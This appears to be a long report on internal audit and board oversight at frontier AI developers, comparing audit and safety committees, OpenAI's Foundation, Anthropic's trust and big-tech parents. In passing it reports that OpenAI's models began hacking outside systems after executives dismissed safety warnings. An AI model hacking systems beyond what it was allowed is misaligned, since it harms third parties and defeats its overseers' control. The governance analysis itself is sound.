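The March 2026 guide moves away from checklists. Reviewers will examine whether an office identifies risks to audit quality and prevents problems, according to CIGIE's *Update of the Guide for Conducting Peer Reviews of Audit Organizations* (2026). That should reveal more about the office's work. But a peer review mainly tests how an office runs its audits, and it can't stop an agency head from pressuring the inspector general or a president from dismissing her.

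### What a developer's claim to conform would be worth

If an AI developer announces that its internal audit "conforms with the Global Internal Audit Standards" but keeps the assessment private, outsiders can learn at least that the company has decided to adopt a recognised set of rules. How much more they can learn depends on how often assessors catch problems.

Suppose executives at 20 of 100 companies regularly get auditors to soften findings. If assessors catch five of the 20 and pass everyone else, 95 companies pass, and 15 of those (16%) have the problem. A pass would lower an outsider's estimate of the risk only from 20% to 16%. If assessors caught 15 of the 20, the risk among companies that passed would be 6%. An outsider can't tell from the pass rate alone which case is closer to the truth.

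A function might claim to conform to the Standards without having had an outside assessment. The IIA counts the five years from the date on which a function formally adopts the Standards, so a developer that adopted them in January 2027 might not need an assessment until January 2032. Until then, the claim would rest on the company's own judgment. That judgment can be wrong. In Hartog's analysis of 44 Dutch functions, 17 claimed to conform, one of them without justification.

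A developer could make its claim much easier to check by publishing:

- the internal audit charter, including which parts of the company the auditors may examine
- the date and type of the last assessment, who carried it out and who chose them
- the rating for each standard on governance and independence, as well as the overall rating
- any essential condition that the board refused, and what replaced it
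- how many audit files the assessors read, who selected them and what period they covered
- whether there was a pre-assessment, and what it found about independence.

The charter matters most for safety, because it sets the auditors' scope and even a perfect rating doesn't cover areas outside it. An outside audit of the developer's safety practices would be a separate exercise.

Developers may object that publication would make auditors less candid in interviews and assessors less willing to criticise. That is a fair reason to keep interview notes private, but not to withhold the ratings. UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, published an assessors' report on its internal audit service that specified the wording the service could use to claim conformance (UN Women, 2023). Security is also a weaker reason for secrecy here than for the audits themselves, because an assessment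 of internal audit need not describe how to steal a model's weights or defeat its safeguards.

The Dutch system offers a compromise, in which a supervisory body reads the full report in confidence and publishes a list of the organisations that passed. A regulator could do the same for AI developers. It should also list those that failed or missed their deadline, because outsiders can't tell from a list of passes why a company isn't on it.

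## Audit committee or safety committee at an AI developer

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, have promised the White House that a committee of their boards will oversee safety audits, but they haven't specified which committee. An audit committee usually has directors who know accounting and are used to dealing with auditors. A safety committee may have directors who understand models, but those directors may also help decide when to release them. The choice affects who can cut internal audit's budget after an unwelcome finding about safety.

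### What the companies have promised

President Trump and leaders of the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It asks companies that train and deploy the most capable models to set up four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems.
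2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

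*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The board commitment is the least firm, because the White House says only that the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance (quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post).

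The external auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the minimum standards they might audit against. They can use the company's existing safety framework until then, but they have no deadline for finishing. A committee that meets in January will probably learn whether the four layers exist, but little about whether they work.

The Accord also doesn't define "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't specify who may carry out the outside assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules. Desai's objection also applies to the board committee, since a director whose company sells computing power to the developer might count as independent under one definition and not another.

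### Is the Accord's internal team internal audit?

The second layer sounds like internal audit, because the Accord distinguishes its team from the people who run the controls. The Accord also mentions internal auditors in its fourth layer, and the second layer's team is the only obvious candidate. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* calls the team "empowered".

But a second-line safety team would also fit the description. The external auditor and the board committee have to be independent, while the published accounts of the Accord don't mention such a condition for the internal team, or any role for the board in appointing the team's head or approving its plan. The December commitments describe the team's task as monitoring model safety, which safety teams already do for management. A company could probably meet the deadline by renaming part of its safety team.

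The difference would matter once the team found something unwelcome. If its head reports to the research director, the research director can decide that the problem isn't worth raising with the board. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. Employees with such a warning need a way to reach directors. Schuett suggests that internal audit could provide one, because it is separate from management but can keep sensitive information inside the company.

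A second-line team can have some independence too. American nuclear regulations require quality assurance staff to report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". An AI developer could copy that wording into its internal team's mandate. Government inspectors can check whether staff at a nuclear plant have this independence, but at an AI developer that job would fall to internal audit, so the company would still need a third line.

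### Commitment 8 of the EU code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Gomez and colleagues explain that Commitment 8 requires a signatory to define, allocate and document responsibility for assessing how well it manages systemic risk, the EU's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The signatory must report the results to its board or an equivalent body.

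The code treats assurance as a separate responsibility from owning, monitoring and overseeing risks, much as the three lines do. It gives a chief audit executive as one example of who might be responsible for assurance. It accepts either a risk committee or an audit committee as the body that oversees risk and, like the Accord, leaves the choice to the company.

### The committees at OpenAI and Anthropic

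OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. In September 2024 it announced that the committee would become independent and that Altman would leave it. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair the committee. The other members would be Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

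OpenAI's leaders brief this committee on safety evaluations for major releases. It oversees launches together with the full board and can delay one until the company has dealt with its concerns. Since a restructuring in October 2025, it has been a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company.

In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI did not mention internal audit or explain how the safety committee would share work with an audit committee. Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing, so no exchange yet requires the company to have an audit committee or publish the committee's charter.

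Anthropic was preparing its own listing at the time. A company listed in the United States must have an audit committee, but the exchanges do not require a safety committee. According to Schuett, Anthropic's safety policy gave some decisions to the full board, such as approving updates to it. The White House's December statement does not specify whether the audit committee or another committee will receive the reports the Accord calls for.

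As of 2024, Schuett found no public evidence that any leading developer had an internal audit function or a board risk committee, though he cautioned that some might have had them without disclosing it. Companies may have created them since. Outsiders would learn more from the Accord if each company published its committee's name and members and said whether a head of internal audit reports to it.

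### Four ways to divide the work

A developer with both committees could arrange internal audit's reporting line in four ways.

| Design | Directors' independence | Expertise | Workload | Legal position if listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit committee oversees all of internal audit | Strict legal tests | Strong on finance and controls, often weak on models | Heavy | Fits the exchange rules |
| Safety committee oversees all of internal audit | No general legal test; conflict if it approves releases | Strong on models, often weak on auditing | Heavy | Audit committee must still oversee internal audit on the New York Stock Exchange |
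| Each committee oversees audits in its own subject | Conflict remains for safety audits | Good match | Shared, with disputes over the boundary | Possible if the audit committee still oversees the whole function |
| Audit committee controls appointment, dismissal and budget; both receive reports | Strict tests for those who control the auditor's job | Each can draw on the other | Shared, with some duplication | Fits the exchange rules |

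### The audit committee

The New York Stock Exchange, unlike Nasdaq, requires every listed company to have an internal audit function, though a newly listed company has a year to set one up. The company's audit committee must help the board oversee the function's performance and must periodically meet separately with the internal auditors.

Federal rules also bar members of a listed company's audit committee from taking consulting fees from the company or being affiliated with it in other ways. Newly listed companies get up to a year to replace members who don't qualify. No general law applies the same test to safety committees.

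A developer listed on the New York Stock Exchange therefore can't move oversight of internal audit away from its audit committee. It can still give other directors a role, because the exchange allows another body to be in charge of assessing and managing risk as long as the audit committee reviews the process in general terms.

The audit committee's obvious weakness is expertise. The exchange requires every member to understand finance and at least one to have experience in accounting or financial management, but no member has to understand a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks.

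Boeing shows what can happen when a board relies on its audit committee to oversee risk. After two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, shareholders sued the directors, alleging that the audit committee handled risk but concentrated on financial risk, and that no committee was specifically responsible for overseeing aircraft safety. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the main claims to proceed, and the case settled for $237.5 million without a trial.

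The ruling relied on a duty that also applies to the directors of AI developers incorporated in Delaware, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for keeping themselves informed about the risks most central to the business. In an earlier case, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied this duty to an ice cream maker whose board had no system for monitoring food safety. The courts have not said which committee must do the monitoring. An audit committee could fulfil the duty if it had enough time to review safety regularly.

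An audit committee may have little time for internal audit because it also has to review the company's accounts. If it gives internal audit only two hours a year, it has five minutes for each of the hypothetical developer's 24 audits.

These directors would fairly easily understand the finding about the 140 engineers, because it compares two sets of dates. They would have more trouble with the chief executive's argument that no harm followed. Federal rules let a listed company's audit committee hire a specialist adviser at the company's expense, but Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a rapid, limited review takes six to eight weeks, and the launch is three weeks away. If only the safety committee can delay the launch, the audit committee would also have to persuade it to.

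### A safety committee that approves releases

The safety committee could act faster, because its directors should already know why it matters to test a model before staff use it, and they might be able to postpone the launch at their next meeting. It makes sense for the auditor to take an urgent problem straight to them.

The auditor would have difficulty examining the safety committee's own work, because the committee would control the audit plan, the budget and the auditor's job. Suppose the safety team told the committee that it had finished every test before staff used the model, and the committee approved the launch on that basis, but access logs show that the statement was wrong. A thorough auditor would ask what the directors saw, whether anyone questioned the dates, and whether they would have approved the launch if they had known.

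Without suppressing anything, the committee's chair could suggest that the auditors concentrate on fixing the access system, which is useful work, and leave the committee's own decisions for next year. Calling the breach a documentation delay would suit the directors as well as the chief executive, because it would make the directors' approval look less careless.

Gomez and colleagues argue that internal audit should examine safety committees, release decisions and powers to override controls, among other things. They also want auditors to be separate from safety teams and insulated from incentives tied to developing or deploying models. A committee responsible for launches can pass those incentives on to the auditor even if none of its members works for the company.

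Audit committees have a similar conflict, because they recommend that the company include its audited accounts in its annual report and also oversee the internal auditors who test the controls behind those accounts. But an external accounting firm, supervised by a federal regulator, also examines the accounts. The Accord's external auditors could eventually provide a comparable check on releases, though they have no agreed professional standards yet.

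Some committees don't formally approve anything, which weakens the conflict but doesn't remove it. OpenAI described its committee's power as the authority to delay a release, so a release can presumably go ahead if the committee stays silent. But if the committee heard about a problem and let the launch proceed, an auditor would still need to ask why.

The company could also send audits of the safety committee's decisions to the audit committee and leave the rest with the safety committee. That works for a review of a single vote, but most safety audits bear on release decisions because they examine the tests, briefings and safeguards that the safety committee relied on. Someone other than the safety committee would have to decide which audits counted as reviews of its decisions.

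Large American banks separate audit oversight from risk oversight. The Federal Reserve requires the largest bank holding companies to have a risk committee that oversees only risk management. The chief risk officer reports to that committee and to the chief executive, while the chief audit executive reports to the audit committee. The Basel Committee's 2015 governance principles also call for separate committees. Internal auditors can therefore criticise a risk committee decision without criticising the directors who control their budget. A safety committee that rules on individual models makes more specific decisions than most risk committees, so AI developers have at least as much reason to keep the roles apart.

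The objection mostly disappears if the safety committee only advises and cannot approve or block releases. At an unlisted developer with a weak audit committee, an advisory safety committee might be the better choice to oversee internal audit. It would need at least one director who understood auditing, and it would have to take an interest in payroll and purchasing as well as models.

### Splitting internal audit by subject

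A company could instead have each committee oversee the audits it understands best. Desai similarly argues that, among outside assessors, technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people might attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, and neither group is automatically qualified to do all the work.

Many audits would concern both committees, however. The engineers' early use of the model is a safety problem, but the auditors found it in the access system, which may also protect the company's accounts. The chief executive would have a reason to argue for sending such an audit to whichever committee he expected to be more lenient.

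Budget cuts would also be harder to resist. In the earlier example, the chief financial officer's proposed cut means dropping eight of 24 audits. Suppose the safety committee oversees ten of them and the audit committee oversees the other 14. The chief financial officer could offer the audit committee a plan in which all eight cuts fall on safety audits. Its directors would lose nothing they were responsible for, and the safety committee would be left with two audits. He could also tell each committee that the other had already agreed to its share.

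The chief audit executive would also have to satisfy two groups of directors and could not be sure that either would protect her. If the audit committee valued her work and the safety committee wanted to replace her, the company would need a rule about whose view counted, and that rule would effectively put one committee in charge.

Some companies might avoid this by having two audit teams, each with its own head. But the safety auditors would then depend entirely on the safety committee, so the conflict over releases would return in full.

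### One committee in charge, two receiving reports

In the remaining design, the audit committee decides the chief audit executive's appointment, dismissal and budget, and both committees receive her safety reports. This suits a listed developer best because it follows the exchange rules, prevents directors who approve releases from controlling her job, and still gets her findings to people who understand them.

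The oil company BP used a version of this arrangement. In the years after the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, its annual reports described a board safety committee that received reports from internal audit. That committee also met jointly with the audit committee to discuss the next year's audit programme.

BP's history also shows the limits of committees. BP already had a board committee for safety, ethics and the environment when the rig exploded. Three years earlier, a panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker had examined BP's American refineries after an explosion in Texas City killed 15 workers. The panel found that the company's safety audits had concentrated on whether legally required systems were in place, and it had concerns about the auditors' qualifications. A better reporting line would not have helped directors much if the auditors hadn't looked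 for the right problems.

Boeing also created a board committee for aerospace safety in 2019, and in January 2024 a panel blew out of one of its 737 MAX aircraft in flight. These cases are a reason not to treat a safety committee as proof that a company is safe, though they can't show whether the committees prevented other accidents.

The board would have to set out in writing what each committee may do for the shared design to work at an AI developer. The safety committee could ask for audits and comment on the audit plan, but not remove an audit from it. The audit committee would have to hear from the safety committee before dropping a safety audit. Both committees would receive safety findings on the same day and in the same words, so that neither would hear the chief executive's version first.

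In the running example, the chief audit executive would send her finding to both committees three weeks before the launch. The safety committee could ask whether engineers had also used the new version before testing, and postpone the launch if nobody knew. The audit committee would handle the chief executive's request to lower the rating, and could insist on a say in the chief audit executive's bonus that year. It would later oversee any audit of the safety committee's decision. The safety committee could correct facts in the audit report but not change its scope or conclusions.

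Small boards will find it hard to give the two committees separate members. Suppose a developer has seven directors, two of whom are executives. Two committees of three need six members, but only the five non-executives are eligible, so at least one must sit on both. This director can usefully explain each committee's concerns to the other, but she should leave the room when the audit committee discusses an audit of a release she voted on.

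The larger danger is that each committee assumes the other is following up. Directors may also receive separate reports from the safety team, the internal auditors and the Accord's external auditor, and Schuett warns that uncoordinated assurance can tire a board and still leave gaps. He recommends combined reports where appropriate. These would save directors time, but they should keep the auditors' own wording, since some findings may be about the safety team. The board should also assign each problem to one committee, which would track it until the company has fixed it.

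A developer could adopt this design and still keep its promise to the White House. The Accord calls for an independent committee that oversees the work and receives the reports, and the published accounts do not mention who must hire or dismiss the internal auditors. The company could name its safety committee as the one the Accord calls for and let the audit committee keep control of the chief audit executive's job and budget.

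## Who counts as the board when a nonprofit or trust stands above the company

The Standards give the main powers over internal audit to "the board", so OpenAI and Anthropic would each have to decide which body that is. OpenAI's safety committee belongs to a nonprofit, and its audit committee belongs to the company that the nonprofit controls. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the directors but has no part in running the company.

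### Two tests for "board"

The IIA usually defines the board as the highest-level body charged with governance, which at OpenAI would be the nonprofit. But when an organisation has several governing bodies, the IIA's glossary defines the board as the body or bodies "authorized to provide the internal audit function" with its authority, role and responsibilities.

This second test is close to circular, because internal audit gets its authority from the board, and the board is whichever body may grant that authority. In practice, the organisation chooses which body counts as the board. It can also split the role, so that a company's audit committee approves the budget and a nonprofit's committee approves part of the audit plan.

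The essential conditions limit which body an organisation can name as its board, because that body must be able to approve the internal audit budget, authorise the dismissal of the chief audit executive and help auditors get access to records. A trust with no say over company spending can't approve that budget. If a developer named such a trust as its board, the charter would look impressive, but the chief audit executive would report to people with little power to support her.

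Whatever the organisation decides, the chief audit executive has to document any feature of the structure that limits her independence. At a developer with a nonprofit above it, one such feature might be that most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. In October 2025 the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit still controls (Fortune, 2025). A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests.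 The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation.

The Delaware and California attorneys general attached conditions to OpenAI's recapitalization, which appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a memorandum OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). The Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. It keeps this power as long as the Foundation holds a special class of shares, which only the Foundation's board can decide to give up. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines.

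The Foundation's safety committee can stop a release. Its chair cannot be a director of the company but can observe every meeting of the company's board and committees. The company promised to set up an Audit & Risk Committee consisting only of independent directors. The California memorandum does not mention internal audit.

The boards of OpenAI's Foundation and the company may overlap almost completely. OpenAI promised only that within a year of the restructuring, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the safety committee's chair, would not sit on the company's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. A company employee therefore helps teach the Foundation's directors when to put the mission ahead of the company's investors.

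The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Outsiders can't easily check whether it has, since directors who changed executives' minds in private might leave no public trace. The Foundation has strong formal powers, but it is unclear whether people who sit on both boards would use them.

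The attorneys general of California and Delaware provide some outside pressure. California's office can meet members of the Foundation's strategy committee twice a year and senior company staff every quarter. It gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or mission, and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the proposal. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom her office considers to be all of humanity.

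### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. It listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, and Nasdaq requires listed companies to have an audit committee but does not require an internal audit function.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026) describes two special shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one and generally uses it to elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share entitles its holder to any of Anthropic's profits.

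Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that four of the five seats were filled when Anthropic filed to go public. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

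If most of the founders can't agree on how to cast their share of the vote, it is split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The founders also lose this share once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

However, others can change the trust's powers. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if they have the employees' support. Employees hold their own class of shares, which votes only on certain matters. To weaken the trust, the founders would therefore have to persuade their staff, which is an obstacle, but perhaps not a large one at a company whose employees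 admire its founders.

The trust's majority also depends on the trustees filling their seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, described a board with seven seats in early October. The trust could fill four of them, but one had been empty since May. The trust's directors therefore held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

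*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing expressly denies the trust any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The trust influences the company by choosing directors and giving advice. Under the IIA's glossary, OpenAI's Foundation is plainly a governing body, whereas Anthropic's trust resembles a shareholder with unusual voting power.

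Anthropic's board chair, Daniela Amodei, is also the company's president. A chief audit executive who raised a complaint with the chair would be raising it with an executive, so internal audit's functional reporting line should run to the audit committee.

### Who could hold each part of the functional line

The table shows what each company's structure would allow.

| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
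|---|---|---|
| Charter | Audit & Risk Committee approves it; the Foundation could protect its main terms through the governance guidelines | Audit committee approves it; the trust could comment |
| Audit plan | Audit & Risk Committee approves it; the Foundation's safety committee could ask for safety audits | Audit committee approves it; the trust could suggest audits |
| Budget | Audit & Risk Committee approves it; the Foundation can ask for company staff | Audit committee approves it; the trust has no role in spending |
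| Appointment | Audit & Risk Committee authorises it; the Foundation chooses the company's directors | Audit committee authorises it; the trust chooses most of the company's directors |
| Dismissal | Audit & Risk Committee authorises it; the guidelines could require notice to the Foundation | Audit committee authorises it; the charter could require notice to the trust |
| Pay | Audit & Risk Committee gives input or approves it | Audit committee gives input or approves it |
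| Private sessions | Audit & Risk Committee holds them; the safety committee's chair may observe | Audit committee holds them; the trustees could ask for their own |
| Escalation | Audit & Risk Committee, then the Foundation's safety committee, which can stop a release | Audit committee, then the full board; the trustees can advise |

The OpenAI Foundation has a way to protect the internal audit charter that Anthropic's trust does not. If OpenAI wrote internal audit's scope and reporting lines into its corporate governance guidelines, the company couldn't weaken them without the Foundation's written approval. Anthropic's directors could adopt the same rule and later repeal it, unless the company put it in a document that is harder to amend.

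The Foundation could also respond to the budget cut in the earlier example, where the chief financial officer wants to reduce internal audit from ten auditors to seven. The Foundation has no direct vote on that budget, but OpenAI Group must provide, free of charge, the staff and services that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore ask for three auditors to examine safety practices on its behalf, though they would still be company employees whose careers depend on the company.

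The safety committee's chair could use the right to observe meetings to sit in on private sessions. If the chief audit executive told the Audit & Risk Committee that executives were withholding test records, the chair could act on what he heard. But if her complaint concerned the safety committee itself, he should leave the room.

Anthropic's structure gives the least protection on pay. Because the founders' company has a majority of the general vote, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company". Nasdaq exempts such companies from the rule that only independent directors may decide executives' pay, although it still requires an independent audit committee. A charter that required the audit committee to approve the chief audit executive's pay would put that decision back under independent directors.

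### Should the line stop at the company's board?

One view is that the functional reporting line should end with the company's directors, who approve the company's spending, hear its product plans and can question its executives. Delaware law also requires them to monitor the company's central risks, and the existence of a trust doesn't relieve them of that duty. A second line to the trustees could bring conflicting instructions. If the trustees wanted four more safety audits and the audit committee wanted four more audits of the accounts, a department of ten auditors couldn't do both.

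The opposing view extends the IIA's reasoning. Trustees who hear only from directors have the same problem as directors who hear only from executives. The trustees are supposed to replace directors who neglect the mission, but they would have to rely on those directors' own account to judge them.

This is a good argument for giving trustees information, but a weaker one for giving them control. To judge the directors, trustees need the serious findings in the auditors' own words. They don't need to approve an audit of travel expenses or decide bonuses.

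### Whose interests the directors must serve

Under OpenAI's undertakings, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This partly addresses the worry that they will put money first. The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public it serves. In principle, both boards should therefore judge a safety finding in much the same way.

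But someone has to decide what counts as a safety issue. Suppose the chief executive convinces the Audit & Risk Committee that the 140 engineers' early use of a model was only a documentation delay. The directors may then treat the finding as ordinary business and consider what it would cost to postpone the launch. Calling it a delay would make the report sound less alarming and also change which interests the directors are allowed to weigh. This would be harder for him to do if the Foundation already had a copy of the report with the auditor's original rating.

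Anthropic's directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. They could lawfully give some weight to the cost of a delay. The trustees have no financial stake, so they are a useful second audience for a finding that is expensive to act on. In early October, loops noted that the trust agreement was not public, which made the trustees' legal duties harder to assess.

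### Secrets and staff

Trustees, like regulators, could leak an audit report. Anthropic's trustees have included people with jobs at a charity, a think tank and a university. At a listed company, an audit finding that might delay a launch could also move the share price, so anyone who read the report would have to keep it secret and avoid trading on it.

These problems are manageable. According to loops, Anthropic must already give the trust advance notice of some sensitive actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The auditors could give the trustees the finding and its rating but leave out technical details that would help an attacker. At OpenAI, the safety committee's chair already receives everything the company regularly shares with its directors, so a separate copy would add little risk.

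Staffing is more difficult. Four trustees with other work can't do much with the results of 24 audits a year unless someone helps them decide which results matter. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Its members might quickly see that staff broke a rule but struggle to tell whether the breach was dangerous. If they relied on the company's safety team to explain it, management would again control what they heard. The trust would need its own adviser, with a budget that the chief executive can't cut.

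### Who can remove the overseers

The Foundation can dismiss company directors who punish an auditor for doing her job, but the overlap between the boards weakens this threat. Suppose a nonprofit has nine directors, seven of whom also sit on the company's board. Removing those seven takes five votes, and only two directors have no company seat, so at least three would have to vote themselves out. Those two can raise concerns, but the nonprofit would need five directors without company seats to be sure of a majority that could act against the company's board.

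Anthropic's trustees are better separated, since none of the four was among the directors loops listed. However, they can't remove the directors the founders elect, and they rely on a power that the founders could take away with employees' support. If the trustees protected an auditor from the chief executive, they would be opposing a member of the group that can start the process of removing that power.

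Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, according to loops. This keeps the founders from simply choosing friendlier trustees, but it also means nobody outside the trust can easily replace trustees who ignore the auditor's reports.

### What foundation-owned companies do

In Denmark, where foundations have long controlled large companies, the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls about three-quarters of the votes in the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. According to the drugmaker's governance reports, internal audit has been under the company's own audit committee, which approves the internal audit charter, plan and budget. The foundation has relied on its votes to control the company. In October 2025, the company's chair and six other directors announced that they would step down after a dispute with the foundation about the board's future membership. The foundation's chair then took over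 as the company's chair.

This precedent supports keeping the functional reporting line at the company. It also shows that a foundation can replace a board within weeks. But the outcome brought the two bodies closer together, which may make it harder for the foundation to judge the company's directors in future.

Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen found that Danish foundation-owned companies performed better financially when the foundation's board was more distant from the company's management. They measured profits rather than audit quality, and well-run groups may be more likely to keep the board and management apart. Still, the finding gives OpenAI a reason to have more than two separate directors.

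American attorneys general have sometimes intervened in charities that control companies. In 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop a charitable trust from selling the chocolate maker Hershey, a sale worth billions of dollars. OpenAI's 21-day notices likewise concern events such as a change of control. An attorney general is much less likely to hear about a dispute over access logs unless someone at the Foundation mentions it.

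### The 140 engineers under both structures

Suppose the finding arises at a developer organised like OpenAI, three weeks before a launch. The chief audit executive rates it high and sends her report to the company's audit committee. The chair of the nonprofit's safety committee also sees the report, because he receives the papers the company regularly shares with its directors. The chief executive persuades the audit committee to treat the breach as a documentation delay. The safety chair disagrees and takes the report to his own committee, which can postpone the launch without waiting for the nonprofit's full board.

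This works only if the report reaches the directors unchanged. If the chief executive gets the head of internal audit to soften the draft first, the safety chair reads the softened version. The head of internal audit should therefore send high-rated safety findings to the safety chair at the same time as she discusses them with management.

Suppose the company then dismisses her, with its directors' approval. The nonprofit could replace those directors, but most of the nonprofit's board may also sit on the company's board and have just voted for the dismissal. A guideline could require the company to give 30 days' notice, with reasons, to the nonprofit directors who don't sit on the company's board. They could use the time to question her, object and inform the attorneys general.

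At a developer organised like Anthropic, the report again goes to the company's audit committee. The trustees see it only if the board has agreed to share such findings. If they see it, they can ask the directors they elected what went wrong and advise them to postpone the launch, but they can't order a delay.

The full board then votes. One of the trust's four seats is empty, so the vote ties, with the three trust directors voting to postpone and the other three voting to go ahead. Under the rules that loops described before Anthropic's listing, the chief executive would cast the deciding vote unless he had a conflict of interest. The directors could argue about whether his wish to keep the launch date is such a conflict. If the trustees had filled the fourth seat with someone who shared their concern, the board would have postponed the launch.

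Both developers would do best to leave the auditor's functional reporting line with the company's audit committee and give the body above the company a few narrow rights. That body should receive every high-rated safety finding in the auditor's own words, meet her privately at least once a year, and be told in advance if the company plans to dismiss her or narrow her charter. A developer like OpenAI could put these rights in the governance guidelines, where the nonprofit can block their removal. At a developer like Anthropic, the trustees could ask every candidate for one of their board seats to commit to keeping these rights.

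## AI labs inside large technology companies

The bodies that oversee OpenAI and Anthropic are supposed to protect each company's mission. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Microsoft AI and xAI belong to companies that want to sell what the labs make. A large parent may already have an audit committee and an experienced audit department, so its lab doesn't have to build internal audit from scratch. But those auditors also have to cover the parent's other businesses, such as advertising, data centres or rockets, and the lab may have no independent directors of its own.

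Group internal audit is a single function that covers a parent company and everything it owns. In the earlier example, ten auditors carried out 24 audits a year, so a parent with 100 auditors could carry out 240 at the same rate. If the lab brought in 2% of the group's revenue and the auditors divided their time by revenue, the lab would get about five audits a year.

Auditors are supposed to base their plans on risk, so a good department would give the lab more than that. But group auditors often measure a risk by what it could cost the group. A breach that might lead to a $50 million fine hardly matters to a parent that earns $100 billion a year, and this measure may leave out harm to people outside the company.

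### What the four parents disclose

All four parents trade on Nasdaq, so the exchange's rules would let them do without internal audit.

| Parent and lab | The lab's place in the group | Oversight of internal audit | Oversight of AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: Google DeepMind | Unit of Google, which Alphabet owns | Audit Committee | Charters of the audit and risk committees don't mention AI |
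| Meta: Meta Superintelligence Labs | Division of the company | Audit & Privacy Committee | The same committee oversees compliance for generative AI |
| Microsoft: Microsoft AI | Division of the company | Audit Committee | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee; full board for AI strategy |
| SpaceX: xAI | Business that SpaceX bought in February 2026 | Nasdaq requires only the audit committee itself | SpaceX has promised the White House a committee but hasn't specified which |

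Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter*, last revised in October 2025, makes the committee responsible for overseeing internal audit's independence, performance and annual plan. The committee reviews the appointment of the head of internal audit, and its chair meets that person separately at least once a quarter. The charter doesn't specify who can dismiss the head of internal audit, who sets that person's pay or who approves internal audit's budget.

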